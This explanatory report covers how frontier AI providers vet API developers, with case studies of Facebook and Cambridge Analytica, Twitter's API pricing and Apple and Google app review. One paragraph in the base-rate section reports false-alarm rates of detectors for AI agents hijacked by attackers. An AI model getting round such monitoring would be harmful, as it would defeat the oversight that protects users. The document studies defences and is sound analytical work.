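# Vetting developers who build on frontier AI model APIs

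## What it means to vet a developer

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and sell access to them in two ways. Anyone can use a chat product like ChatGPT directly, and businesses can connect their own software to the same models through a model API, an interface through which a customer's program sends requests to a model on someone else's computers and receives answers. The company that runs the model is the provider. A person or organisation that builds a product or internal tool on the API is a downstream developer, and whoever uses the product is an end user. Vetting is how the provider decides, before and after access begins, which developers to let in and what each may do.

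Much of the vocabulary comes from banking. Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and what they want the service for. *Recommendation 10*, which the Caribbean anti-money-laundering body CFATF publishes for its members, requires a bank to identify the customer, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, understand what the account is for, and keep checking that transactions fit that purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI. It proposes that a developer of models with both beneficial and dangerous uses should write one policy on which uses deserve access and another on how to establish a user's identity and trustworthiness.

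### From the provider to the end user

For example, a six-person shop that sells bicycle parts online might want a bot to answer customers' questions. Someone at the shop opens an account with a provider, enters a card number and receives an API key, a secret string that the shop's software attaches to every request. When a customer asks about a late delivery in the chat window, the shop's server looks up the order and sends the provider the question, the order details and the shop's standing instructions (answer only questions about our products and deliveries). The model produces a reply, the server passes it to the chat window, and the provider bills the shop.

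The provider now has the shop's account details and the text of the request, but not the customer's identity. Every request comes from the shop's server under the shop's key, so ten thousand people asking about brake pads look like one account sending ten thousand requests. The text may include a name, but nobody has checked it. The shop may not know much more about the customer if its chat window is open to every visitor.

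Developers can partly remedy this by attaching a label to each request that stands for one end user. They make the label by running the user's email address or account number through a one-way function (a hash), so the provider can tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI recommends these labels, which it calls safety identifiers, but does not require them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also leaves the choice to the developer in its *API Safeguards Tools*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to models that OpenAI rates as high-risk for hacking, give developers a reason to use identifiers. After suspicious traffic, OpenAI may block only the user concerned if the developer uses identifiers, but can cut off the developer's whole organisation otherwise. If the bicycle shop ran its bot on such a model without identifiers, one visitor could take the bot offline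 for everybody.

Even then, the block applies to a label rather than a person, so OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which only the developer can notice. KYC therefore passes to the developer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users register and log in, and says asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds the end users of products built on Claude as well as the developers, though most of the shop's customers probably haven't read it.

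### What a provider can check

A provider can look at the person who applies, the organisation behind them, the purpose they state, the finished application and the traffic it sends.

Verifying a person's identity usually means checking a government ID and a selfie. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, divide this into three steps: single out one real individual, confirm that the documents are genuine, and confirm that the applicant is their rightful owner. The guidelines cover only people, not organisations, and don't address whether a person is suitable for the service. After a successful check, the provider knows whom to look for if something goes wrong, but not what the person intends or who will be using the account next month. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the cost of a commercial ID check at under two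 dollars a user and expects it mainly to leave an audit trail and deter some people.

Business verification establishes that the applicant's organisation exists, appears in a company register and has authorised the applicant. A stricter version also identifies who owns and controls it, which makes it harder for a banned party to return under a company name. But a shell company can have valid registration documents, and a real start-up looks much like one on paper, with a recent founding date, a single director and no customers. A large, well-known firm passes easily, but the check provides little information about each employee who can use its API key.

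A developer can state a false purpose on a form as easily as a true one. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to help a virus escape immunity might ask it in exactly the same words. Institutional affiliations and biosafety certificates are harder to fake, but requiring them can shut out legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue them. The stated purpose is more useful later, when the provider can compare it with how the developer uses the model. If the bicycle shop declared a customer-service bot and then sends thousands of requests about breaking into networks, the provider can act on the mismatch without first settling whether any one request was harmful.

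A provider can vet **the finished application** in a pre-launch review, before the public may use it. The reviewer can see whether strangers can type whatever they like, whether they have to log in, and whether the bot stays on topic when someone tries to push it off. The risk depends heavily on the design. OpenAI notes that sending a customer's query to the best-matching existing support article can be safer than having the model write an answer from scratch. A bicycle bot built that way can do very little harm, whoever is using it. But the application runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it the day after approval or show the reviewer something other than the real product.

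Monitoring API traffic is the only check on what the customer actually does. In the process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, software sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. But monitoring produces evidence only after the customer has access. Later investigation also depends on whether the provider has stored the prompts and answers, and some customers have contracts under which it keeps none. For those customers, OpenAI adds safeguards that act on individual requests. Reading a request also doesn't establish its purpose, and OpenAI accepts that its cybersecurity safeguards will occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work.

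### When to check

At sign-up, the provider has little to check beyond the person, the organisation and the stated purpose, because the product often does not exist yet. Everyone must pass this check, including students and hobbyists who may never send more than a few requests, so any extra document or delay affects every customer.

A request for more capability is a better time to ask hard questions, because fewer customers make one, they want something specific, and many already have a record of past traffic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic run tiered access programmes, which give vetted customers in fields such as security and biology more capability or fewer refusals. Approval under OpenAI's cybersecurity programme covers only a named person or service, a particular project and a particular model, so it does not carry over to a firm's next project.

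Checks during continued use catch changes that happen after the initial paperwork, such as a new owner, a redesigned product or a stolen account. Besides reading traffic, a provider can ask for identity documents again when an account's activity no longer matches its declared business, much as a bank may re-examine a customer whose transactions no longer fit their profile.

### Four problems behind the same request

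Suppose the bicycle shop's account starts producing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. The provider's logs could look much the same under four explanations, and the right response depends on which one is true.

The developer may be malicious. For example, someone might claim to be building a tool for a bicycle shop that doesn't exist, when they opened the account to write phishing emails. If they sign up under their own name, they will correctly pass an ID check, but the check can still deter abuse and give investigators somewhere to start. The account's traffic is most likely to expose the scheme, and the provider should then close the account.

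A developer may also be careless, and its users do the harm. The shop is real, but its chat window has no log-in and no limit on what people may type, so strangers are using it as a free general-purpose model. The shop passes checks on the person, the organisation and the purpose because everything it declared was true. Looking at the app itself would have revealed the missing controls. Anthropic suggests fixes that a small firm could manage, such as user accounts, a restricted set of prompts and suspension for repeat violators. A permanent ban would punish the shop without stopping the strangers from finding another open chat window.

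When an identity is false or shared, the person on file is not the person using the account. Identity verification is designed to catch forged and borrowed documents, but it does much less to stop a real person from passing honestly and then lending or selling the account. Unofficial resellers, or shadow APIs, can give many people access through one account. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, using several accounts to avoid detection, and giving a banned party access, but most of the evidence needed to enforce these rules appears after sign-up.

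The last possibility is a stolen key. The shop accidentally published its key along with some code, and whoever found it can now send requests as the shop. The account details are all still true, but none of them describes the thief. The main clue is a sudden change in traffic. OpenAI treats signs that someone else has entered an account as a security matter, separate from its safety suspensions, and tells customers to replace exposed keys. A provider can also limit where a key works. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist security model, OpenAI has customers list the network addresses they will send requests from.

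### The base-rate problem

Most people who open an account have no bad intentions. When the base rate (the share of applicants who intend misuse) is low, even a fairly accurate check produces far more false rejections (legitimate customers refused or suspended) than catches.

In this invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are malicious. Its check catches 80% of the malicious accounts and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. It stops 400 malicious accounts and rejects 19,990 legitimate customers, about 50 for every malicious account stopped. The provider then stops checking every account and applies the same check only to the 10,000 accounts that ask for a risky capability, of which 200 are malicious.

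| Invented figures | Check every account | Check only requests for the risky capability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious accounts among them | 500 | 200 |
| Malicious accounts stopped | 400 | 160 |
| Legitimate customers rejected | 19,990 | 196 |
| Malicious accounts that pass the check | 100 | 40 |
| Malicious accounts that never meet it | 0 | 300 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. It catches 80% of malicious accounts and wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 40. Across all accounts, those odds start at 1 to 1,999, and a rejection raises them to only about 1 to 50. Among accounts asking for the risky capability, they start at 1 to 49 and rise to about 1 to 1.2. To reach the same odds across the whole million, the provider would have to cut its false-rejection rate from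 2% to about 0.05%.

The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of screening. CBS News reported a US estimate for lie-detector tests on 10,000 workers, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,606 innocent workers, while one set to fail only 39 innocent workers would catch two spies. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) considered a hypothetical defence against phone impersonation that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of honest calls proceed. If one call in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are justified, but if one in a thousand is, only 8.3% are. They point out that checking only at high-value decisions raises the effective base rate, which is the argument for the narrower check.

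Real false-rejection rates for AI providers are hard to find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. That is roughly one reversal for every nine or ten appeals, but it is not an error rate, because the figures cover all of Anthropic's products and a wrongly banned customer may go elsewhere without appealing.

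The narrower check leaves some malicious accounts unvetted. In the invented example, 300 of them never face it. They don't get the risky capability, but they keep the ordinary model, which is enough for writing phishing emails. Another 40 pass the check and get the capability. The broad check would be no better at stopping those 40 if it worked equally well on every group. It would stop 240 more malicious accounts, but it would also reject 19,794 more legitimate customers, or about 82 for each extra malicious account stopped. Those customers would also lose more, because someone who fails the narrow check can still use the ordinary model. Whether 82 is too many depends on how much damage an account can do with ordinary access. The narrow check may also work less well than the example assumes, since people who take the trouble to apply for a dangerous capability are probably better prepared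 than the average fraudster, and the check might stop fewer than 80% of them.

Monitoring has to deal with the 300, and it has its own base-rate problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector was set to catch 80% of attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, the same base rate as in the narrow check, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, ten times as many as the invented check. It flagged nearly 12% of ordinary harmless activity and a larger share of the harmless cases chosen to be difficult. Only one of the main detectors compared was right in more than half of its alerts at the 2% base rate.

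## Facebook and Twitter: checks on outside developers

Facebook opened its developer platform in 2007 so other companies could build games, quizzes and other apps for its members. When someone installed an app, a screen listed the data the app requested, such as their birthday or the pages they had liked. If they agreed, Facebook sent the data to the developer through an API. Unlike a model API, Facebook's gave developers copies of personal information that they could store on their own computers.

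A person who agreed also gave the developer information about their friends. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists dozens of kinds of data, from photos to work history, that a developer could collect about people who had never installed its app. These friends saw no permission screen. They could opt out, but the setting was on a page about apps, away from the main privacy settings, and very few people changed it. Facebook had settled a case over this practice in 2012 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, but continued it. It settled the 2019 case too, without admitting the allegations.

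Facebook generally did not screen developers or their apps before giving them access, the department alleged. Developers ticked a box to accept the Platform Policy, which required apps to request only the data they needed and banned them from passing it to data brokers. Facebook's software checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody checked what the policy said. With at least 36 million apps on the platform in 2012, staff could hardly have inspected every one, as Apple did with iPhone apps, but they also routinely granted broad permissions without checking those requests.

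Facebook had evidence of a problem in September 2013, when it audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee was surprised at how much data Facebook was giving out "for no obvious reason". Money also affected how Facebook treated developers. At one point that year, it considered asking apps that spent more than $250,000 on mobile advertising to confirm that they needed their data, while cutting off apps that spent less.

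### Kogan's app and Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, launched a Facebook app in November 2013 and named it CPW Lab after his research group. Facebook (2018) told US state attorneys general that Kogan had presented it as a research tool, and it seems to have been one at first. Kogan (2018) told the British Parliament in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* that between 5,000 and 15,000 survey participants logged in through the app, under terms that promised academic use. An identity check would not have stopped him, because he really did hold a university post and was already working with Facebook on joint studies.

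In early 2014 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate SCL Elections became interested in research by other Cambridge psychologists, who had predicted people's personalities from the Facebook pages they liked. The consultancy wanted to score American voters this way, which required data on millions of them. But on 30 April 2014 Facebook announced version 2 of its API, which stopped developers from collecting detailed information about users' friends. The limits applied to new apps immediately, while existing apps had up to a year to switch.

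Cambridge Analytica had no existing app, so it needed a partner who did. It first approached David Stillwell, a researcher whose myPersonality quiz had already produced a large data set, but he refused because of data-protection concerns, according to *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) by the British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Kogan then offered to do the work with his own app, which still had the old access. The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) describes this access as part of his appeal as a partner.

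Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), on 29 May 2014. Six days later it agreed with SCL Elections to collect Facebook data in 11 US states, score people's personalities and match the scores to voter records. Kogan renamed his old app instead of registering a new one, which would have come under the new limits. He also replaced the app's terms, removing the references to academic use and giving GSR the right to sell the data. The app later became known as thisisyourdigitallife.

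The new terms contradicted Facebook's ban on selling data. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told a British MP that the company had not read all of the app's terms before allowing it on the platform, according to NDTV's *Facebook Didn't Read the Terms and Conditions for the App*.

The survey firm Qualtrics recruited participants over the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars each. About half initially refused to give the app their Facebook data. The FTC alleged that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifying information, although it did collect participants' Facebook user IDs. Kogan trained an algorithm on participants' survey answers and likes, then used it to predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the survey.

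Official accounts differ slightly on how many people installed the app. The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 in the United States, Facebook about 300,000 worldwide, and the ICO up to 320,000. The best-known figure, 87 million people affected, is Facebook's estimate and includes both the installers and their friends, or roughly 290 people per installation.

That estimate is probably too high. Facebook (2018) told two committees of the German parliament that it had not kept the dates on which people installed the app, so it counted everyone who might have been friends with an installer at any point while the app could collect friends' data. In Germany, it counted 309,815 potentially affected friends from 65 installations.

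The data that reached Cambridge Analytica covered fewer people. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2019), put the number at about 30 million Americans in its own case against Facebook. By the end of May 2015, Kogan had handed over their names, birthdays, locations and personality scores, along with some of their likes. He also gave data on about 30 million people to another company. Kogan told Parliament that the scores were highly inaccurate and correct on all five personality traits for only about 1% of people. Even if the scores were that inaccurate, the names and birthdays had still left Facebook.

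### What app review caught

Facebook introduced app review with version 2 of its Graph API. An app needed no approval to ask for a user's public profile, email address and list of friends who used the same app. For anything more, the developer had to explain each permission and show a reviewer how the app used it. Reviewers asked whether the data improved the user's experience and whether the app had a current, direct use for it.

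The process was quick and apparently reduced unnecessary permission requests. Manole (2014), in *An Update on Login Review*, reported for Facebook that reviewers had handled more than 25,000 apps in six months, taking less than a day per app on average. The average number of permissions an app requested fell from five to two. Between April 2014 and April 2018, Facebook rejected more than half of the apps submitted. Many of the common reasons Manole gave were practical, such as apps that crashed or instructions a reviewer could not follow, so a rejection did not necessarily mean that the developer had bad intentions. Facebook did not publish how many rejected developers fixed the problem and got through, so its false-rejection rate is unknown.

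Facebook told the attorneys general that Kogan "tried and failed" to clear the new review, which his app had to pass to keep access to anything beyond basic data under version 2. The published criteria gave reviewers good grounds to refuse his request for wider permissions, because a personality survey has little obvious use for that much data about its users.

But a refusal had no immediate effect on an existing app. Facebook (2015) told developers that apps would keep unapproved permissions until 30 April 2015. The SEC dates the recruitment of the 270,000 survey-takers to the summer and early autumn of 2014. Kogan could therefore collect the data months before any refusal took away his access.

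The criteria also concerned the data an app would receive in future, and did not require a developer to account for the data it already held or say who had received it. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ICO found that Facebook let developers keep data they had already acquired and took no steps to verify that Kogan's use was academic. A reviewer could have noticed that an app introduced as a university research tool had changed its name twice in the summer of 2014 and now belonged to a company, but the reviewer's task was to decide whether the app needed certain permissions.

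Facebook learned of the transfer from a report in *The Guardian* on 11 December 2015. Six days later, it banned the app and began asking everyone involved to delete the data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica first told Facebook that Kogan had shared only personality scores. In June 2016, Kogan admitted in a signed certification that he had also shared names, birthdays and likes. Cambridge Analytica certified only in April 2017 that it had deleted this underlying data.

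Facebook had no good way of checking these certificates. The ICO, which searched Cambridge Analytica's offices in March 2018, concluded that the company had not deleted all the data promptly, despite its assurances. Employees said that some models built from the data might still exist. The ICO (2020) later told Parliament in a letter that it could not always tell whether data it found had come from Kogan's app. The ICO had already fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, partly for failing to make suitable checks on apps and developers. Facebook later agreed to pay without admitting liability (Hunton, *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*).

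### Customers who kept the old access

Facebook delayed the change for a year because many apps relied on friends' data, and their developers needed time to rewrite the code and sometimes to find another business model. Switching off the old API overnight would have broken products that people were using. But the delay helped the developers who had collected the most data, because new developers with the same plans did not get the extra year.

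Some companies got longer than the year. The Department of Justice alleged that Facebook privately let more than two dozen companies, including dating apps and retailers, keep access to friends' data after April 2015. Some kept it for years. A few had access that began as a test and lasted until June 2018. *Facebook reveals data sharing with 61 companies* (The Irish News, 2018) covered a wider group that received extra time, including an accessibility app that got eight months.

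Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) defended some of these arrangements by distinguishing a list of someone's friends from the friends' private information. The distinction is fair for companies that received only lists, but the department's complaint also describes permissions covering friends' religion, relationship status and likes.

Facebook evidently lacked a complete list of its exceptions, which a platform needs to end old access properly. In July 2019, more than four years after the deadline, Facebook's *Cleaning Up Data Access for Partners* (2019) admitted that some partners could still get friends' data through old code, which supported features such as syncing contacts with another service. The company called this its mistake and ended the access.

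### The clean-up

In March 2018, after new reports about Cambridge Analytica, Facebook (2018) paused app review and began investigating every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes. During the pause, legitimate developers could not get new permissions approved. When review resumed, many existing apps had to apply again by 1 August to keep their permissions. Less than four years earlier, a review had taken under a day, but Facebook's *App Review Deadlines Approaching* (2018) gave an average wait of seven weeks for several kinds of access, including business verification.

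By September 2019 Facebook had examined millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands. In Facebook's *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*, Archibong (2019) said that the suspended apps came from only about 400 developers. Many were test apps that had never reached the public. Facebook suspended many others because their developers had not answered requests for information. It banned a few apps for reasons such as sharing data improperly.

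Court documents unsealed in Massachusetts on the same day gave a more precise total of 69,000 suspended apps. AppleMagazine's *Facebook Suspends Thousands Of Apps But User Impact Unclear* (2019) reported that Facebook had suspended most of them without any serious investigation. If the 69,000 apps belonged to the same 400 developers, each had about 170 on average. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse Facebook found. Archibong wrote that the company had confirmed no misuse beyond the cases it had already made public.

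One of the banned apps was myPersonality, the quiz whose creator had turned down Cambridge Analytica. Facebook said the app had shared information with researchers and companies under limited protections, and that the people behind it had refused an audit. A developer could apparently reject one misuse of the data and still handle the data in a way Facebook considered unacceptable.

Facebook could not have found every case even with more investigators. According to the Department of Justice, the company had no organised system for tracking the data it released, so it could not establish where most of it had gone or how developers had used it. Suspending an app stopped new requests but did not delete copies already stored on outside servers.

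### The 2019 FTC order

The FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook in July 2019, and an order changing how the company must oversee developers. A US court approved the settlement in April 2020. Under the order, a developer must certify every year that it follows Facebook's rules and state its purpose for each type of user data it can access. Facebook must cut off access to any type of data the developer fails to certify. If the developer does not certify at all, Facebook must cut off its access to all covered data unless the developer corrects the failure within 30 days.

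Facebook must also monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and test their compliance at least once a year. It must base its response to a violation on the violation's severity, the developer's malicious conduct or past record, and the law, so it cannot be more lenient with big advertisers.

A certificate alone would probably not have stopped Kogan, who broke the Platform Policy after agreeing to it when he created his app. More usefully, existing access now expires unless the developer renews it, so Facebook can remove abandoned apps and developers who cannot explain why they still need data, without first proving that anyone misused it. The duty to test developers every year matters more for those willing to lie.

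Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, still reviewed apps in 2026. It tells developers that reviewers test an app by following the instructions the developer submits, and that developers can resubmit if they think a rejection was wrong. In preliminary findings, the FTC said developers could get user data through either public APIs, which are open to every developer, or partner APIs, which Meta grants company by company through a separate approval process.

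### Twitter's application form and its price list

Developers used Twitter's API to read public posts and to publish posts automatically, so the main worry was spam. In July 2018 Twitter began requiring anyone who wanted new API access to apply for a developer account and describe what they planned to build. It also said it had removed more than 143,000 apps between April and June of that year for breaking its rules. Existing developers did not have to apply straight away.

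The removals came before the application form, so they do not show whether it worked. Twitter could detect spam in an app's posts, but an applicant could describe a spam tool as something harmless. The company therefore combined the form with limits on all developers, honest or not. By default, a developer could register up to ten apps, and an app needed special permission to publish more than 300 posts and reposts in three hours.

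Twitter later also used applications to give some people more access. From January 2021, academics who passed a separate review could collect up to 10 million posts a month without paying. This programme did not last long. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company announced the end of free access. Musk argued that scammers were abusing the free API and charging about $100 a month and checking ID would largely solve the problem.

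The new free tier was mainly for publishing posts. For $100 a month, a developer could read 10,000 posts, a thousandth of what an approved academic had been getting for free. A later $5,000 tier allowed a million posts, and *Wired* reported that large-scale access started at $42,000 a month. A profitable spam operation can treat $100 a month as a business expense, but that is often too much for a student or the maker of a free weather bot. Many small developers shut down their bots rather than pay.

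The best measure of the effect on researchers is a 2023 survey of 167 academics and civil-society researchers, which the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran for Reuters. Respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. The survey could not count projects that never began, and the people most affected may have been more likely to answer. Still, most respondents had previously been reviewed and approved by Twitter or had openly used its public data for years. No comparable public figure shows how much spam the price prevented.

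By late 2025, Twitter, now X, was testing usage-based pricing instead of monthly tiers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### How far the comparison holds for model APIs

Kogan could keep Facebook's data after losing access because he had a copy of it. A model API customer does not get a copy of the model, so if the provider closes the account, the next request fails and any product that depends on the model stops working. Because a mistake in admitting a customer is easier to correct, it is more reasonable to admit customers after a light check and monitor what they do.

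How well closing an account works depends on the misuse. A fraudulent chatbot needs a new answer for every message from a victim, so closing the account interrupts the fraud. But someone who needs only one dangerous answer can keep it after the account is closed, just as Kogan kept his data set. So can a customer who has collected millions of answers to train another model. To prevent these uses, the provider has to check the customer or block the request before sending an answer.

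A model provider also receives the text of each request, while Facebook could see which data a developer took but not what happened to it afterwards. Having the text helps only if someone reviews it. Facebook's own audit found extraordinary volumes of requests in 2013, yet the company let existing apps continue until 2015. Because it was missing installation dates, Facebook later could not accurately count the people affected. A provider that stores no prompts or answers would have similar trouble reconstructing a case.

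Facebook's decision to give existing apps another year on its old API is the part of its experience most directly relevant to AI companies. Facebook could have closed the old API the day it announced the new one, but it kept it open because its customers' products depended on it. An AI company that tightens its rules will face the same pressure from paying businesses. A grace period may well be justified for a business whose software would otherwise stop working, but the provider can make the old access conditional on the customer staying the same. Kogan's app had a new company behind it, a new name and new terms allowing it to sell data, and Facebook could have ended the app's grace period over any of these changes before the survey began.

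## How Apple and Google review apps and their makers

Apple and Google inspect apps before the public can download them from the App Store and Google Play, whereas Facebook let most apps onto its platform without looking at them. Apple and Google check the developer first, then the app, and keep checking after release.

A rejection by Apple matters more than one by Google, because in most countries iPhone owners can get apps only through Apple's store. Android owners can use other stores or install apps directly from websites (sideloading). Google is now extending its identity checks to the developers of those apps.

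### The path of one app

Suppose the bicycle shop wants to release a phone app for ordering parts. It enrols as an organisation, pays Apple $99 a year and Google a one-time fee of $25, and gives both companies a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit business identifier from the data firm Dun & Bradstreet. The number is free but can take up to 28 days to arrive, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions* on developer verification. Google Play has required the number since August 2023, as Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* (2025) noted.

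The shop then uploads its app. Google runs more than 10,000 automated safety checks on every app it publishes, and uses generative AI to help its human reviewers find malicious patterns. Its tools also warn developers about common mistakes, such as a broken privacy policy link, before they submit an app. Apple's software looks for malicious patterns, compares the app with others, and flags suspicious changes in updates for reviewers to concentrate on, according to the company's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). A reviewer at Apple then tries the app.

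If the payment page crashes, Apple rejects the submission and tells the shop which guideline it broke. The shop can reply with screenshots, fix the fault and resubmit, or appeal if it thinks the reviewer misunderstood the app. A developer who loses their account can appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which EU law requires, describes these channels.

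Apple reviews both new apps and updates, and Google rechecks apps after publishing them. Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, runs on users' phones and scans apps from any source, so Google can already warn users about an app, or block it, without knowing who made it. In 2025 Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play.

### What the companies count

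Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives far more detail than Google's annual summary. In a 2021 settlement with developers, Apple agreed to publish such figures, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). A dash in the table means Google's summary has no figure.

| 2025 | Apple App Store | Google Play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | – |
| Submissions rejected (Apple) or apps blocked (Google) | 2,093,244 | over 1.75 million |
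| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 | – |
| Developer enrolments refused | over 138,000 | – |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | over 80,000 |
| Appeals against account closure | 10,127 | – |
| Accounts restored after appeal | 499 | – |
| Published apps removed | 166,899 | – |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 | – |
| Apps restored after appeal | 423 | – |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions and presents all two million rejections as part of its work against malicious software. But about 65% of the rejected submissions broke a rule in the Performance category, which covers crashes and unfinished apps as well as hidden features. Only 7% broke a rule in the Safety category. Apple also counts submissions rather than apps, so if the bicycle shop's payment page crashes in two successive reviews, that counts as two rejections. The removals also had mixed causes, with 90,608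 for fraud and 72,271 from a clean-up of outdated apps.

Changes in the number of blocked apps or closed accounts don't indicate much about harm. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* reports that Google's account bans fell from 333,000 in 2023 to 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. Google attributes the declines to its checks discouraging bad developers. Apple closed 146,747 developer accounts in 2024 and 193,035 in 2025, and it presents the increase as evidence of vigilance. Both companies may be right, but Google's figures would also fall if it were missing more bad apps. To measure the harm prevented, someone would have to estimate what the blocked apps would have done and how many equally bad ones got through.

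When developers appealed, Apple restored about 5% of closed accounts and under 2% of removed apps. Apple says this is because most of these cases involve fraud, which is plausible. But Apple judges the appeals itself, so the low success rate is weak evidence that its original decisions were correct.

The EU complaints, though few, give a little more detail about reversals. In the year to July 2025, developers filed 48 complaints about removals and account closures. Apple took an average of four days per complaint and reversed five decisions. In three of the five, the developer had supplied information to address a violation. In the other two, Apple investigated and found evidence for keeping the accounts, so it had probably been wrong to flag them.

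### Bad apps that passed review

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of app distribution and payments. At the 2021 trial, Trystan Kosmynka, who ran Apple's App Review, testified that about 500 people handled roughly 100,000 submissions a week. That is 200 submissions per reviewer, or 12 minutes each in a 40-hour week with no breaks. By 2025 Apple was handling about 175,000 submissions a week. A team of the same size would have had less than seven minutes for each, so Apple must have hired more people, sped up or relied more on software.

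Epic's lawyers also presented an internal message in which Eric Friedman, who worked on fraud at Apple, compared App Review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. In her September 2021 ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless accepted that human reviewers can protect people from deceptive apps in ways that automated tools cannot, and she decided most of the case in Apple's favour.

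In June 2021 *The Washington Post* published an analysis of the 1,000 highest-grossing apps in the App Store. It judged nearly 2% of them to be scams, with estimated revenue of $48 million. Top sellers are not a representative sample, so the share for the whole store could be higher or lower. But Apple takes a commission from these apps and had ample opportunity to notice them.

More recent evidence concerns "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised image. Both stores ban them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January 2026) searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". The researchers tested dozens of the top results and apps from a list CNBC had shared. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and used only free features. When an app had no free features,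 they sometimes relied on templates advertised on its home screen.

The researchers found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store, with 38 in both. Apple said it removed 28 after receiving the list, and Google removed 31. The researchers were looking for offenders, so their counts can't be used to estimate what share of all apps can do this. The 705 million downloads they reported include downloads by people who used the apps for other purposes, such as making a talking avatar or trying on clothes.

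Many of the apps would have looked harmless to a reviewer. DreamFace offers to animate photos and its terms forbid sexually explicit content, but it produced a topless video when the researchers typed a request for one. The Polish developer of a dress-up app, who apparently had not noticed the problem, agreed that his product should not have made such images and released a stronger filter for Android the same day. A reviewer who tried only the advertised features of an app like his could easily have missed the problem too.

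Other cases are harder to excuse. An iPhone app called Bodiva had a template named "Show Off Body" that removed a woman's clothes with one tap, so a reviewer could have found it without typing anything.

The stores had not solved the problem by April. Campaign for Accountability, the nonprofit that runs the project, described another round of searches in its *TTP Report* (2026). The searches found 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's. Anyone could have run them, and both companies had known since January which words to try. About 40% of the apps could depict women as nude or scantily clad. Apple's search box completed "AI NS" as "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more. Thirty-one of the apps identified had age ratings that made them available to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Apple removed 15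 apps this time and Google removed seven.

### Identity checks for apps outside Google Play

In August 2025 Google announced that all apps on certified Android devices would have to come from verified developers, including apps from other stores and websites. Certified devices come with Google's own services. They make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to F-Droid, an open-source app store cited by The Hacker News (2026).

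Google's plan requires developers to prove their identity and register each app, but Google does not inspect the app. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. The aim is to stop people from releasing a new malicious app under a new name each time Google takes one down.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a scam from Southeast Asia. A scammer phones someone, claims that their bank account is in danger and talks them into sideloading a "verification app". The app is malware that reads the login codes sent by the victim's bank, which lets the scammer empty the account. On-screen warnings do little good when the scammer is on the phone telling the victim to ignore them.

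Google's main statistic is that it found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. But Google Play both reviews apps' content and checks developers' identities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The fall in banned accounts since 2023 fits Google's claim that identity checks deter repeat offenders, but Google was also improving its scanning and adding testing requirements during those years.

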